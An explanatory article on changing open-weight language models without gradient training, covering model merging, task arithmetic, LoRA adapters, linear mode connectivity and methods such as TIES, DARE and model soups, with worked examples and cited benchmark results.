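# Changing open-weight AI models without training: model merging and direct weight edits

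## What are open weights, and what counts as changing them without training?

Open weights are the learned numbers of an AI model, published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A language model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen consists almost entirely of these numbers; the program that uses them is short and similar across models. Some developers offer a model only through a website or a paid interface, so outsiders can send it text but cannot change it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

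People usually change a downloaded model by training it further on new examples. A method that takes less computation is to change the weights directly by averaging two models, adding the difference between two models to a third, copying layers from one model into another, or overwriting a few selected numbers. The best-known family of these methods is model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one set. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace it to work from 2018 on averaging several saved versions of a network from a single training run, and consider it a mainstream part of language-model development today.

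### Weights, layers and the running sum

A model's weights are stored in tables of numbers called matrices. The model's basic operation multiplies a list of numbers by a table to get another list. For example, if the table has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) and the input is (1, 2), the first output is 2×1 + 0×2 = 2 and the second is 1×1 + 3×2 = 7. Changing the 3 to a 4 makes the second output 9. Every method of altering a model without training changes its outputs in this way, but the tables are enormous. The open-weight families that Song and Zheng list as common material for merging range from half a billion weights in the smallest Qwen2 to 405 billion in the largest Llama 3. A saved set of a model's weights is called a checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes.

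Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and a final table turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can draw on the list for "parcel" a few words earlier. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one table, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the layer as communication across positions alternating with local rewriting.

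Neither block replaces the list that comes in. Each computes an amount and adds it on. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a view that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out in detail. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of models, write one layer as two additions:

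h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

Here hₙ is the stream after layer n, and Attnₙ and MLPₙ are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. Substituting each layer into the next gives a plain sum: the stream after any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that every block has added so far. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues treat as approximately part of the neighbouring tables.)

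Two kinds of edit depend on this structure. Every layer of a given model takes in and outputs lists of the same length, so a copied layer can be inserted anywhere in the stack and the model will still run, though it may not write sensible text. Each block also adds to the stream through its last table, so editing that table changes what the block can add. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a small change early in the stack can carry through to the output.

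Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Mixtral, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Song and Zheng report that DeepSeek-V2 uses 21 billion of its 236 billion weights at a time.

### Training, running and calculating

A base model is the released model from which people make fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data, such as medical questions with good answers.

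Gradient training, the method behind both, runs in a loop. A program feeds the model a batch of example text, and the model gives a probability for each possible next token. This is called a forward pass. The program compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and calculates one number, the error, that measures the mismatch. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. These slopes are the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then fetches the next batch. The computer has to hold the weights, the gradient and, with the usual training algorithms, extra running records for every weight. OpenAI never released GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, but researchers often use it as a yardstick. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the graphics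 memory for fully fine-tuning it at 1.2 terabytes, more than three times the size of its checkpoint.

Using a model takes only forward passes. Chatting with it or running it on test questions doesn't change its weights, and the computer doesn't have to calculate gradients or store the intermediate results needed for them.

A model's weights can be changed by doing arithmetic on its files, without running the model. For example, a program can average two checkpoints by taking the number at the same position in each, say 0.56 and 0.48, writing 0.52 to a new file, and moving on to the next position. It measures no error and uses no example text, which helps people outside the company that made the model, because publishers of weights often keep the training data private. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit for merging language models, can do this on an ordinary processor by working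 through the files piece by piece.

### Adapters

Hu and colleagues write the weights after full fine-tuning as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the base weights and ΔΦ is the change. They note that ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. Researchers who work on merging call this change a task vector and compute it by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.

An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that does the work of that large change. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the kind Hu and colleagues introduced, training leaves each original table W₀ alone and adjusts two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The adapted table is

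W = W₀ + BA

Adapters are small because B and A are thin. A square table in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million weights. With a thinness, or rank, of 4, B and A together hold 98,304, roughly one for every 1,500 in the full table. Hu and colleagues attached such pairs to only two kinds of attention table, which cut the file to be saved from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred specialised versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus a hundred adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. B starts as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

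An adapter is therefore a product of gradient training, although making one takes relatively little compute. It is also a compressed task vector. As *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) explains, the product BA, times a fixed scaling constant, is exactly the fine-tuned table minus the original. Mergekit includes a tool that does the reverse, extracting an adapter from a fully fine-tuned model and its base. The result is only approximate, because the change made by full fine-tuning may not fit into two thin tables.

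### Three grades of "without training"

A change to a model is training-free if someone can compute it without gradient training of the altered model. The procedures people describe with this term, or looser ones like it, differ considerably in what they require, so it helps to grade them.

Grade (a) is pure arithmetic on weights. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, gives a complete example in its *LoRA* guide. The example uses two adapters for the same base model, Mistral-7B, one trained on example answers and the other on people's preferences between answers. A few lines of code add the two with the coefficients 0.7 and 0.3. The merge doesn't require running the model.

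Grade (b) is arithmetic plus forward passes to choose among candidates. The 0.7 and 0.3 in the guide are only an illustration. To look for the best pair, a person could make eleven merges, from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 in steps of 0.1, run each on the same test questions and keep the one that scores highest. Evolutionary optimisation, one of the families that Song and Zheng survey, automates the search. A program proposes recipes, scores the resulting models, and varies the better recipes to produce the next batch. Neither method uses gradient updates, but both require test questions with known answers and a machine that can run the model many times. Some edits need forward passes before the arithmetic, to measure something inside the model, and these are also closer to (b) than to (a).

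In practice, (a) and (b) overlap. Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide advises that coefficients above 1.0 typically give better results, and it merges three adapters with coefficients of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.0. This advice presumably came from trial and error, so a person who follows it does only arithmetic but benefits from a search that others ran.

Grade (c) is arithmetic followed by repair training, so it is not training-free. Copying layers is the clearest case. Hugging Face's LoRA guide shows how to turn a model with layers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into one with layers 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Mergekit can do the same copying, and if the builder stops there, the result belongs to grade (a). The Hugging Face version gives every layer in the longer stack its own adapter so that fine-tuning can continue. The guide cites a published 10-billion-weight model whose makers expanded the 7-billion-weight Mistral-7B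 this way and then trained it. Mergekit also has a tool for assembling ordinary models into a mixture-of-experts model, and Arcee AI offers its output "either for direct use or for further training". The same assembled model can therefore be grade (a) if used directly and grade (c) if trained further. A high score after that training is not evidence of what the arithmetic achieved, and treating it as such is the easiest mistake to make when reading claims about merged models.

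All three grades reuse earlier training. In the standard merging set-up that Song and Zheng describe, several parties fine-tune copies of one base model for different tasks, and the copies are then merged. Someone also had to train the base model. Even an edit to a single model changes weights that gradient training produced. The term "training-free" is accurate for the final step but leaves out the cost of the earlier ones.

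### Two meanings of "merging"

"Merging" can also mean adding one adapter's changes to its base model's weights, which is how the LoRA guide uses the word. Running a base model with a separate adapter can be slow, so Hugging Face's software has a function that computes W₀ + BA for every adapted table and stores the result as ordinary weights. The result is the same fine-tuned model in a different form, not a combination of several models. The step can be reversed because, as Hu and colleagues note, subtracting BA gives back W₀, and the software has a function for that too.

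In the *Model merging* guide, from the same documentation, "merging" means combining several pretrained models into one, which is the sense that matters here. The models being combined can themselves be adapters, as in the Mistral example above, which makes the term more confusing. A published model described as "merged" may be a blend of five models or a single fine-tuned model whose adapter has been folded into its weights, and only a list of what went into it shows which. Anyone counting merged models has to separate the two cases before trusting the count.

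### Reading a score

The effects of merging or editing are nearly always reported as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Differences between scores are given in percentage points, not per cent.

Hu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Full fine-tuning scored 78.7% and LoRA scored 86.6%. That gain is 7.9 percentage points, which is a 10% increase on full fine-tuning's score and a 37% cut in wrong answers, since the error rate fell from 21.3% to 13.4%. All three descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees "37%" without its definition will picture a gain much larger than 7.9 points. Gains from here on are in percentage points unless a sentence gives another unit.

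The same experiment shows the risk of relying on one test, because RTE gave the most favorable result of the eight tasks. Averaged over all eight, the methods differed by 0.8 points (86.4 against 87.2), and Hu and colleagues copied the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications instead of running that training themselves. On a larger version of RoBERTa, the RTE gain was also only 0.8 points, with a variation between runs of plus or minus 2.5, so there may be no real gain.

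Selection can also inflate scores in grade (b). Someone who builds fifty merges and keeps the one that does best on a test has partly selected for luck, so its score on that test will tend to overstate its ability. A fair score requires questions that weren't used to choose the merge.

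## Why can the weights of separately fine-tuned models be added together?

Averaging two checkpoints weight by weight makes sense only if the weight at each position plays the same role in both. In networks trained from different random starting points it usually doesn't, and averaging two good networks then produces a useless one. Models fine-tuned from the same base model generally keep these roles aligned, and nearly all merging relies on this.

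### Hidden units have no fixed order

A very small network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the problem. It is arranged like a feed-forward block, and the function between its two tables replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden unit is one entry in the list between the tables. Network B below is a copy of network A with its two hidden units swapped.

| Network | First table (rows) | Second table | Hidden units for input (5, 2) | Output |
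|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 5, 2 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2, 5 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 3.5, 3.5 | 0 |

A and B give the same output for every input, because the entries in B's second table are in the swapped order too. But averaging their weights produces a model that outputs zero for every input.

The same trick works in a network of any size. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, write the reordered table of layer ℓ as

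W̃ₗ = Pₗ Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ

where Pₗ is a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the units of layer ℓ, and Pₗ₋₁ᵀ undoes the shuffle of the layer before. This freedom is the network's permutation symmetry. Song and Zheng count the equivalent versions: a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴸ of them. One layer of ten units already has 3,628,800, and two separate training runs have no reason to arrive at the same one.

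A transformer's weights can change in even more ways without affecting its output, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists them. The parallel parts of an attention block, called heads, can be in any order. You can rotate the residual stream if you rotate every table of weights that reads from it or writes to it to match. Inside a head, you can multiply one table by any invertible matrix if you multiply its partner by the inverse. The last two changes are continuous, so a transformer has infinitely many equivalent versions, and sorting the units into the right order would not be enough to line two of them up.

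Networks from separate training runs also differ in more than the order of their neurons. They learn partly different things, so even the best possible alignment of their neurons may leave a mismatch that averaging cannot repair.

### One low-loss region

Researchers call the error that training reduces the loss. If each checkpoint is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, all the weighted averages of two models lie on the straight line between them, and the question is whether the models along that line still work. Ito and colleagues define the loss barrier as the largest excess over the endpoints' own losses:

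B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ loss(λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B) − λ·loss(θ_A) − (1−λ)·loss(θ_B) ]

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, and λ is the share given to θ_A. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. Networks A and B in the table don't have it, because the networks at both ends of the line work but the one in the middle doesn't.

The idea grew out of research on training rather than on combining skills. In 2018 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints, a method they called stochastic weight averaging. According to Song and Zheng, the average landed in a flatter part of the loss surface and did better on new data. The same year, Timur Garipov and colleagues found that curved low-loss paths join independently trained networks even where the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle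 and colleagues defined the straight-line version, in which loss stays low along the line between two networks, and showed that it holds for networks that share the early part of their training. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average models fine-tuned from one base with different training settings. This improved accuracy without making the resulting model slower to run.

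Song and Zheng call the shared starting point the most important single factor for large language models, for two reasons. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so the copies stay in the low-loss region where the base model already was. It also keeps the units in place. Unit 7 has the same job in every copy on the first day of fine-tuning, and small updates rarely hand that job to another unit. The effect of distance appears in a bound that they quote:

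loss(average) − ½[loss(θ_A) + loss(θ_B)] ≤ (S/8) · ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

S is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves, and the last factor is the squared distance between the models. Halving the distance cuts the largest possible damage to a quarter. When the models are far apart, the bound is too large to rule anything out. It therefore explains why models that are close together merge well, but it doesn't prove that distant ones can't.

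A low barrier is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it concerns one loss on one dataset. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory mainly covers models trained on the same dataset. Someone who merges a coding model with a medical model wants one set of weights that does well on both kinds of question, which neither parent does.

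### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the usual statement of what such a merge needs. Task arithmetic is the practice of adding task vectors to a base model or subtracting them from it. Let θ₀ be the base weights, τₜ the task vector for task t, αₜ its coefficient, and f(x; θ) the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The task vectors show weight disentanglement if

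f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is an input of task t

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

On a medical question, a perfectly disentangled merged model behaves as if only the medical vector had been added, and on a question outside every task it behaves like the base model. It can still give bad answers, because if the medical vector alone makes the model worse at medicine, the merged model will be just as bad.

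Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that this condition is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended, so its contribution is to give people something to measure. They add one task's vector to the model, then count how often the predictions on that task's inputs change when a second task's vector is added too. In CLIP, a family of models that link images with text, these changes were rare near the base weights and became more common when the coefficients rose above 1. Networks with random weights lacked the property, so it comes from pre-training, the long first stage of training that produces a base model.

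A simpler explanation was already in circulation, namely that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output changes in proportion to them. If that were true, the effects of two task vectors would add up for the same reason that two small price rises do. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it by building a linearised model, which replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the base weights:

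f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

They fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks, including recognising car models, satellite photos, traffic signs and handwritten digits. In one test they added all eight vectors to the base model. In another they subtracted one task's vector to make the model forget that task, while keeping 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image recognition test. The table gives results in per cent for the smallest of their three models.

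| Version | Accuracy with eight vectors added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Same vectors in the linearised model | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning in linearised form | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

The drop from 71.4% to 57.1% counts against the simple explanation, since the merge was using parts of the network that the linear approximation leaves out. But the linearised model kept a larger share of its individual versions' performance, and it lost less of its other abilities when made to forget a task. Its vectors interfered with each other less, although each one improved performance less on its own.

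Fine-tuning in linearised form from the start gave the best result in all three columns, and on the largest model it raised accuracy with eight vectors from 85.1% to 88.5%. This is of little use to someone who downloads finished models, because whoever does the fine-tuning has to choose the linearised form in advance, and the merged model has to run in that form too.

The definition assumes that tasks share no inputs, which fits eight separate image collections better than language. For example, a French question about drug doses belongs to both a French task and a medical task, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

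To explain why pre-training produces this property, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes that a model will be disentangled if it uses different internal features for different tasks. A geometric sign of this would be weight vectors at right angles to one another. The paper's method, OrthoReg, pushes the weight updates towards right angles during fine-tuning, so it too must be applied before merging.

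### A proof for a very small transformer

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding task vectors works in one simplified setting, without assuming that the network behaves linearly. The transformer has one layer and one attention head. Every task is a yes-or-no classification whose label depends only on whether tokens of one kind outnumber their opposites in the input.

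They add the first task vector in full and the second with a coefficient λ. A number α describes how the tasks relate. It is positive if learning one helps with the other, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. The merged model does both tasks if

λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small constant. Unrelated tasks therefore need slightly more than the full second vector, and tasks that help each other need less. For unrelated tasks, any λ of zero or below is enough for the model to fail at the second task while keeping the first. The guarantees also hold for low-rank versions of the task vectors, which is the form that adapters take.

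An experiment with coloured digits shows how the relation between tasks matters in practice. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers controlled how strongly colour predicted the answer in each of two datasets. They tried values of λ between −1 and 2 and kept the best.

When the colour cues were unrelated, the merged model scored 91.8% and 88.4% on the two datasets, about 3 and 6 points below the separately fine-tuned models. When the cues were contradictory, with red meaning odd in one dataset and even in the other, it scored only 79.5% and 62.5%. Subtraction with unrelated cues lowered accuracy on the second dataset to 50.3%, about chance level for a two-way question. With contradictory cues, subtraction lowered it to 5.0%, so the model had reversed its answers rather than forgotten them. When the cues agreed, no value of λ removed the second task without harming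 the first.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried unlearning on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and report that the results agreed with their theory. Their proof covers only one-layer models whose tasks are majority votes over tokens. It is still unknown whether the same condition holds for other tasks in models with dozens of layers.

### Few coefficients, and too much fine-tuning

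Merging may also work with so little data because the search for coefficients is restricted. Someone who merges nine fine-tuned models by choosing nine coefficients can reach only weighted sums of the nine task vectors, a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions. This acts as regularisation, which means limiting a fitting procedure so that it doesn't fit accidental patterns in a small dataset.

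Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, found that the restriction mostly makes merged models perform worse. They used the same held-out data either to search for the best coefficients or to train all the merged model's weights by gradient descent (for language models, they trained an adapter instead). Training gave better results on their nine image tasks and four language tasks, even with only one image per class.

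For the smallest image model, training after plain task arithmetic added 17.7 points. The gain disappeared (−0.04 points) when the researchers kept only the part of the change that some choice of coefficients could have produced, so the better weights were outside the space that the coefficients can reach.

Restricting the search to weighted sums did help when data was very scarce. With two tasks and only 53 classes between them, gradient descent did worse than the coefficient search at the smallest data sizes and overtook it as the data grew. So implicit regularisation explains why a coefficient search is safe with a handful of examples, but not why a good model should lie among the weighted sums. The gains from training also come from repair training, grade (c), so they aren't evidence against pure arithmetic as a first step that takes little compute. Yang and colleagues found that starting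 from a merged model beat starting from the base model, and that better merges led to better models after training.

Li, Tang and colleagues ask instead how the fine-tuning of the parents affects the merge. They split the merged model's error into two parts. The optimisation error measures how badly it fits the training data, and the generalisation error measures how much worse it does on new data. To limit the second part, they bound how far the merged weights would move, on average, if one training example were replaced:

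average squared change ≤ 16η² Σ λᵢKᵢ (σᵢ²/nᵢ + 3bᵢζᵢ²/nᵢ)

For parent i, λᵢ is the merge coefficient, Kᵢ the number of fine-tuning steps, nᵢ the number of training examples, σᵢ² the noise in its gradients, bᵢ the batch size, and ζᵢ² how far its task differs from the average of all the tasks. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Longer fine-tuning lowers the optimisation error but raises this bound in direct proportion, so past some point a parent that is better at its own task merges less well.

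The same formula suggests that deleting conflicting weight changes before adding them, as some merging methods do, helps because it lowers ζᵢ². This explanation fits best for methods that remove entries whose signs disagree, and less well for DARE, which deletes entries at random.

The evidence is much less rigorous than the mathematics. Li, Tang and colleagues merged image classifiers from 15 random groups of tasks, using four different numbers of fine-tuning steps from 1,000 to 4,000. The loss rose steadily with more steps for some networks and fell for others, which they attributed to each network having a different best number of steps. A theory that allows a rise, a fall or a peak in between is hard to refute with four settings. Their analysis also assumes that the coefficients are positive and sum to one, which excludes subtraction and the coefficient of 1.4 that worked best for the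 unrelated digit tasks.

### Merging models from different bases

Models that don't share a base have to be lined up with each other to be merged. Recent work has done this at several scales, but the methods for larger and more different models rely more on training or on changing one parent very little.

Small image classifiers can be merged by arithmetic alone. Weight matching, the older approach, reorders one network's units to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. Ito and colleagues instead look for an order in which each network's weights give zero when applied to the other network's signals, so that both computations can run side by side in one set of weights. They then add the weights rather than average them, because averaging would halve the signals at every layer. This method merged a classifier of handwritten digits with one of clothing, and two classifiers that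 had each learned a different half of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. Weight matching worked poorly in both cases.

One version of the search uses only the weights, so it requires no training. Earlier work had found that networks could be combined without any reordering if they were wide enough, with 8,192 units per hidden layer in one case. The search reduces the width needed, but width still matters.

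Li and Shen learn an alignment between transformers that have the same architecture but were pre-trained separately. They keep the order of heads and units found by weight matching, then use gradient descent to adjust the rotations and other continuous changes until the models along the line between the parents have low loss. These adjustments don't change either parent's output. The procedure needs data and gradients from the merged model, so it isn't training-free. It brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million weights and left small barriers for models with billions. A low barrier here shows that the merge is about as good as its parents, but doesn't show that it combines different skills. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to mixture-of-experts models.

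Models of different sizes have weight tables of different shapes. Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, used a crude conversion on pairs of Qwen models. They either padded the smaller model with zeros and layers that do nothing, or cut the larger one down to the smaller one's size. They then took a weighted average without aligning the models first.

Padding Qwen2.5-14B and merging it with Qwen2.5-32B gave an average of 75.3% over 16 benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for the 14B model and 74.2% for the 32B model. Mixing a cut-down 32-billion-weight model into Qwen2.5-3B raised the smaller model's average from 54.6% to 57.2%. In these merges, one parent's share was only 1% to 5%. Performance collapsed when each parent's share was between 10% and 90%. The merged model is a slightly altered version of one parent, and the high barrier between the two parents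 remains.

Part of the gain may not come from the other parent. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.7% unmodified, 68.1% after Fan and colleagues added random noise of matching size, and 70.3% after the merge, so noise accounted for about half of the improvement. On RTE it accounted for much less (64.3%, 65.7% and 72.6%, in the same order). The scores also vary between comparisons. Unmodified Qwen3-14B gets 67.1% on a coding test in one comparison and 75.0% on the same test in another, a gap larger than most of the gains they report. They also used benchmark results to choose the mixing share. With the share fixed at 2%, the average for Qwen2.5-3B rose by 0.9 points instead of 2.6.

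*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers direct averaging ill-posed across model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The models differ in the number and width of their layers, and even parts with the same role store what they have learned in different coordinates. The paper's method, HeteroFusion, works on adapters. It pairs modules by role and uses a small amount of data from the tasks involved to train a separate network, which predicts a correction to the target model's adapter from the source models' adapters.

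Moving skills from Qwen to Llama this way gave an average F1 score of 71.4 on six tasks of extracting information from text (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds). Llama models fine-tuned directly on each task scored 78.4. The method transfers a good part of the skill, but it requires example data and a training run.

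## How do the main merging methods combine models?

Most merging methods go through the parents' files one position at a time and turn the numbers at each position into a single number. They differ mainly in how they treat disagreement between the parents. Four weights are enough to show this. Take a base model with the weights (1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and two models fine-tuned from it, with the task vectors

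A = (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.3)

B = (−0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.2)

Fine-tuning raised the first weight in A and lowered it in B. It lowered the second weight slightly in both, changed the third only in B, and raised the fourth in both. Changes in real models are much smaller. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002. The table shows the weights each method produces.

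| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Parent A | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Parent B | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Plain average | 1.05 | −0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Task arithmetic, scale 1 | 1.10 | −0.70 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.08 | −0.62 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| TIES, top half kept, scale 1 | 1.40 | −0.50 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
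| DARE, half dropped, one random draw | 1.80 | −0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Iso-C, scale 1 | 1.30 | −0.85 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

Combining weights position by position requires the models' weight tables to have the same shape. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually meet this requirement, but some fine-tuners add new tokens, which lengthens the embedding table. By default, Arcee AI's mergekit gives the merged model every parent's tokens. If a parent lacks a token, mergekit uses the base model's embedding for it. If the base model lacks the token too, mergekit uses the embedding from the only model that has it, or an average if several do.

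### Averaging and model soups

Plain averaging of N parents is

θ = (1/N) Σ θᵢ

and a weighted average replaces 1/N with coefficients αᵢ that sum to 1. On the first weight, the parents' opposite changes leave the average at 1.05, close to the base. On the third, only B had changed anything, and the average keeps half of that change. With ten parents it would keep a tenth. This dilution is the main weakness of averaging models that have learned different things.

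It matters much less in a model soup, whose parents have all learned the same task. Running all N parents and averaging their answers (an ensemble) is another way to combine them, but it takes N times as much computation per question. Averaging the weights gives nearly the same result, at least for image classifiers. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) compared weight averages of two classifiers with ensembles of the same two and found a correlation of 0.99 between their accuracies, with the ensembles slightly ahead.

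Song and Zheng describe two kinds of soup. A uniform soup averages every version. A greedy soup starts from one version and tries the others in turn, adding version i to a soup of k versions only if

loss((k·θ_soup + θᵢ)/(k + 1)) < loss(θ_soup)

on held-out data. If it starts from the best single version, it can't end up worse than that version on the held-out data. Twelve versions take eleven trial merges, compared with 4,095 if someone tested every possible combination. The trials make greedy soups grade (b), whereas a uniform soup is pure arithmetic.

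Other methods give every weight its own coefficient. Fisher merging estimates how strongly each parent's predictions react to a small change in weight j, calls this Fᵢⱼ, and calculates

θⱼ = Σᵢ Fᵢⱼθᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ

If the first weight mattered three times as much to A as to B, the merged value would be (3 × 1.4 + 0.7)/4, or about 1.23. The method estimates importance from squared gradients on example data. It never uses the gradients to update a model, so it counts as training-free, but Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) point out in *TIES-Merging* that computing them takes a lot of memory. RegMean, a related method, solves a regression for each table so that the merged model's internal signals stay close to the parents'. The statistics it needs on those signals take up as much space as the model.

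### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues wanted to add or remove abilities in a finished model, and they defined the operation on changes to the weights:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ αᵢτᵢ

Here θ₀ is the base model, τᵢ a parent's task vector, αᵢ its coefficient and λ an overall scale. The vectors in the example add up to (0.1, −0.2, 0.5, 0.5), and at scale 1 the merged weights are (1.1, −0.7, 0.7, 1.3). The third weight now gets B's whole change. The changes to the first weight still conflict: +0.4 and −0.3 nearly cancel, which leaves it far from both parents. The fourth weight ends up higher than in either parent because both parents raised it and the sum includes both increases.

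Adding N task vectors to the base model at scale 1/N gives the average of the N fine-tuned models, so two parents are averaged at scale 0.5. Task arithmetic extends averaging by also allowing larger and negative coefficients.

Conflicts on single weights are less serious if the vectors as a whole don't oppose each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different image tasks were usually close to right angles. The most similar pairs came from related tasks, such as two sets of satellite photos. They speculate that right angles let the vectors add with little interference. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives zero at a right angle. For A and B, the sum is −0.12 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.06 = −0.05 and the angle is about 99 degrees, so they hardly oppose each other overall, even though they nearly cancel on the first weight.

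Adding and subtracting can also be combined to fill a gap in the data. To sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative without any labelled Yelp examples, Ilharco and colleagues used

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

where the last two vectors come from training on unlabelled reviews. T5-base, a small text model from Google, scored 93.0% on Yelp this way. It scored 92.3% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels alone and 93.4% after fine-tuning on Yelp labels, so the arithmetic recovered more than half of a small gap.

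### What happens when coefficients are too large

With a single task vector, scale 0 gives the base model and scale 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Scales above 1 give weights that were never tested in training. At scale 3, the example model's weights would be (1.3, −1.1, 1.7, 2.3), mostly far outside the range of its parents' weights. If the weights move too far, the model leaves the low-loss region around the base and loses both its added abilities and its general ones.

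Adding more parents has a similar effect even if the coefficients stay the same. The sum of twelve equally long task vectors at right angles to one another is about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as long as one of them. Their average is only 0.29 times as long, which is safe but keeps only a twelfth of each change. The best scale is usually in between, and people find it by testing.

Yadav and colleagues show that a poorly chosen scale can make a merged model worse than plain averaging. They merged eight fine-tuned image classifiers with the recommended scale of 0.4, which moves the model 3.2 times as far as averaging does. The merged model scored 60.4% on average, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging and 70.1% for a scale tuned on held-out data. For a larger version of the same model, 0.4 worked almost as well as the tuned value (83.3% against 84.5%), so a scale that works for one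 model may be wrong for a smaller version.

Comparing scales between recipes is risky because methods define them differently. Yadav and colleagues note that, when merging N models, a scale of 1 in TIES resembles a scale of 1/N in task arithmetic, because TIES averages the models' changes while task arithmetic adds them. Mergekit lets users set separate coefficients for different layers, or for the attention and feed-forward tables, so a merge may not have a single scale.

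### Subtracting a task vector

Subtraction is the same operation with a negative coefficient:

θ = θ₀ − ατ

Subtracting half of A from the base gives (0.8, −0.45, 0.2, 0.65). The third weight stays at 0.2 because A doesn't change it. The result lies on the straight line through the fine-tuned model and the base, on the far side of the base.

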